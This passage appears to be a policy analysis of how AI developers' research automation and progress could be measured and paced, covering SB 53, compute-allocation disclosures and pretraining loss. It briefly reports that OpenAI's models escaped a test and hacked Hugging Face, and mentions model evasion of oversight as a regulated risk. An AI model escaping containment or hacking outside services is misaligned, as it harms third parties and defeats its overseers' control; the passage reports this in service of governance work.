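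Defenders of a compute threshold usually argue that it only has to be a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before a model exists, and the threshold exempts thousands of small companies from paperwork. Regulators can then examine the remaining models by other means. Both laws partly fit this defence. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer even if its later models fall below it. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations.

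The filter fails if a company reaches the frontier without crossing the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this is becoming easier. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* provides a way to respond by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

### What the law asks about internal use

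Of these rules, SB 53 comes closest to covering research inside a company. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of these assessments.

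These duties concern catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not require developers to report how much research the agents do or how fast the models are improving. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they handle the risks. If agents designed 5% of one company's experiments and 60% of another's, the two companies could publish nearly identical frameworks.

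New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Incident reporting would not normally reveal a research speed-up, because a speed-up is not in itself an incident.

The rules may become stricter. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but it asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). That month, Anthropic's chief executive also outlined possible federal legislation, including speed limits to prevent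 full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Enforcing such limits would first require agreement on how to measure the speed.

### Measuring automation inside a company

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026. Four of them bear most directly on software progress.

| Metric | Possible sign of automation or faster progress | How it can mislead | Commercial sensitivity, as rated by Chan and colleagues |
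|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of R&D spending | Compute takes a growing share | Bigger training runs and dearer chips have the same effect | Moderate |
| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more prompting and reviewing of AI work | Company priorities change, and thinking away from the screen goes unrecorded | Low to moderate |
| Distribution of compute | Internal inference grows faster than customer inference | Companies may sort the same job differently | High |
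| Compute efficiency | The same test score takes much less compute than a year ago | The cause could be better data, better algorithms or larger scale | Low to moderate |

The capital share is the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D costs × 100

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on R&D compute and $1 billion on staff and other research costs, so its capital share is 80%. If agents let it halve its staff and other costs, the share rises to 89%. But the share also rises to 89% if the developer doubles its compute spending to train bigger models and automates nothing. If it instead moves $600 million of chip time from ordinary experiments to agents, the share stays at 80%. The metric therefore misses the least visible form of automation, in which a developer reassigns chips it already has to agents.

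To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that recognises what is on a researcher's screen and sorts it into categories such as coding, analysing results and checking AI output. A move from coding to checking would be good evidence that agents had taken over the coding. The measure becomes less useful later, because it would not show whether an hour of prompting directed three agents or three hundred.

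A breakdown of compute by purpose would show the use of AI agents inside a company. If customer inference and internal inference both double, the company has probably just grown, but if internal inference quadruples while customer inference doubles, the company's own staff or agents are using a larger share. Chan and colleagues consider this breakdown fairly feasible because developers already track their compute closely.

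Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides part of such a breakdown, with measures of AI-led research, agent oversight, and how the company divides its compute. For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If R&D cost at least $6 billion in the first half of the year, as the company's filing implies, 12% comes to roughly $28 million a week or more, an amount outsiders could not have identified from the company's total spending.

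One week's figure can't show a trend, and it depends on Anthropic's own definition of AI-driven research. The public would learn much more from a second figure of 24% a few months later, measured using the same definition. Anthropic wants other developers to measure the same things. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

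Many of the 14 metrics record automation only after it has happened, and they can understate its importance. Suppose agents do nearly everything except choose research directions, which people do slowly. If agents took over that choice too, research might speed up enormously, yet the measured share of automated work would rise only slightly. Companies might also report low figures because they fear government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations collect some of the data or check it.

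### Accounting for every chip

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a much fuller breakdown of compute, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. A developer accounts for all its GPU-hours, and an independent auditor checks the account.

1. The developer logs every job on its chips. A research job's entry includes its owner, code and data. An inference job's entry includes the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens and, unless the customer has a no-storage agreement, the transcript.
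2. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work. They convert the different kinds of chips into one unit and estimate how much capacity sat idle.
3. The developer publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimate of the error.
4. The auditor verifies the disclosure.

The log would let the auditor distinguish customer work from the developer's own research, which power sensors can't do. An agent that fixes a bank's software and one that fixes the developer's training program both perform inference, but the first request comes from a customer's account and the second from an employee's. The entries for an internal agent and any research jobs it launches also point to each other, so the auditor can trace even a large training run to the agent that started it.

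Dean and Larsen invent two example disclosures, one from a company developing at full speed and one from a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that the developer later uses for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
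| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows add up to the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

Such a disclosure would have revealed changes that don't show up in spending totals, such as moving chips from customers to research. But it measures only what goes into research, so a developer whose algorithms suddenly improve six times as fast could report 64% both before and after. The split also combines experiments by people with experiments by agents. The log contains the information needed to separate them, and an extra line for research that agents started would make the disclosure much more useful for tracking automation.

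The developer has a strong incentive to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen therefore want each disclosure to describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the research not labelled as capabilities, with large projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute for that research went to capabilities, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. A reader would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from its description.

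A developer could also rent chips that never appear in its log, or hide research among customer requests whose transcripts it doesn't keep. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. They would first put the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 requires, then move it to documents where false statements bring real liability, such as financial reports.

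The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Many projects do both. For example, a set of difficult programming tasks might test whether a model cheats, and could later be used to train models with reinforcement learning.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a workable definition of capabilities activities. Limiting those activities must slow AI progress substantially, companies must not be able to escape the definition by redescribing their work, and experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, so that companies can still use their remaining compute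 for safety work and outside customers. They would ignore work that uses little compute. When in doubt about other projects, they would count them as capabilities research.

Ignoring small computing jobs makes sense for a limit on compute, but less so for tracking software progress. The Transformer took very little compute to develop, so a disclosure rule that exempted small jobs could have missed the lab's most valuable project.

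### Publishing pretraining loss

A different proposal is to measure the models themselves before post-training. A pretrained model reads a text it has never seen and, at each point, assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), so better predictions give a lower loss. If three tokens in a row get probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is

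(0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity is e^loss, here about 2.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction underlies most other progress in AI, and proposes the measure as a common scale for developers. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

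According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

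Public test scores had shown no second acceleration by September 2026. If OpenAI had published its losses as it trained each model, outsiders could have noticed the change months before they did. A developer can also measure the loss of a model it has not yet released or never will.

Loss alone would not have shown the clearest acceleration in the public record, which came with the first reasoning models in 2024. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mostly through post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the ECI scale, the gap is about a year and a half of progress at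 the recent rate.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, so a loss-based limit would give developers a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also find better training methods while waiting for the limit to rise, then use them all at once.

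Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this last concern and add that someone could steal or leak the unused methods in the meantime. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better AI despite the limit. They support the proposal anyway, because they would rather have an imperfect standard that developers can improve than none.

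Developers could also manipulate the figure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite despite its ability. An auditor would spot this trick immediately, but might not spot a subtler one. Honest cases can also be difficult, for example when a developer switches from training its models to predict the next token to training them on a different objective.

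Even without manipulation, losses from different developers are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a line of code into ten tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into eight with an average of 1.0. The second average looks worse, but both models have a total loss of 8, so they predict the line equally well. Reporting loss per character would fix this. The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI tested on a small amount of its own code, so its curve could exaggerate progress if its newer models had trained on more code of that kind. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily build a shared test set.

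### Which figures would be most informative

Loss falls when a developer improves its software or uses more training compute. So OpenAI's curve is evidence of faster pretraining progress, but it doesn't show whether software caused it. Developers could separate the two effects by publishing each model's training compute with its loss.

Suppose a new model reaches a loss of 0.76 with 10^26 operations. The developer trains a few small models with last year's methods and extrapolates from them to estimate the compute those methods would have needed to reach the same loss. If they would have needed 6 × 10^26 operations, pretraining software has become six times as efficient. This applies Chan and colleagues' efficiency metric to pretraining, and it avoids the guesses about compute that make outside estimates unreliable. A similar comparison of test scores after post-training would cover reinforcement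 learning.

The result would still not show whether faster software progress came from agents or from more experiment compute. Outsiders would need the efficiency gains and the compute breakdown for the same months to tell. The strongest evidence for a software-only acceleration would be a developer whose efficiency gains sped up while its experiment compute stayed flat and its agents took over more of the work. If the gains sped up only when experiment compute also grew, the case for a hardware bottleneck would be stronger.

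A deliberate slowdown could supply some of this evidence. In Dean and Larsen's two examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, or to 0.3 of its former level. If a developer already had ten times its original research labour, the earlier formulas imply that its research would slow to 55% of the previous pace in the square-root case and 32% in the bottleneck case. This is a bigger difference than current data show, because compute has been growing too fast to reveal a bottleneck. The calculation holds research labour fixed, but the agents also run on the compute that the company is cutting, so labour would fall too and both results would be lower.

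### What rivals could learn

Competitors also learn something from each of these disclosures. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses shows rivals more clearly where the company stands, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs that disadvantage.

Some disclosures would help competitors more than others. A rival can learn from a loss curve that a large improvement is possible, but not how to achieve it. A breakdown of compute is more revealing. If a company suddenly triples the compute it uses for synthetic data before a strong release, its competitors will know to investigate synthetic data. The log in Dean and Larsen's proposal is far more sensitive, because it contains the code and data behind every experiment. An auditor needs those details to tell capabilities research from other work, but a spy could use them to find that research too. A method can be a few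 lines long, so a single leaked entry might give away a year's advantage.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide averages. Averages protect secrets well but can hide an acceleration at one company. If one of four equal developers doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 25%. Publishing the figures six months late would also protect secrets, since rivals may have found the method themselves by then. But it would double the half-year delay before the public could detect an acceleration from test scores.

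SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but JD Supra notes that they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. A regulator could later check whether a redaction hid a technique or just an unfavorable number.

How much a company wants to keep secret can also depend on what its rivals have published. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Nathan Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contained the company's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic withheld those figures on 5 November and published a loss curve a month later, after OpenAI had published one.
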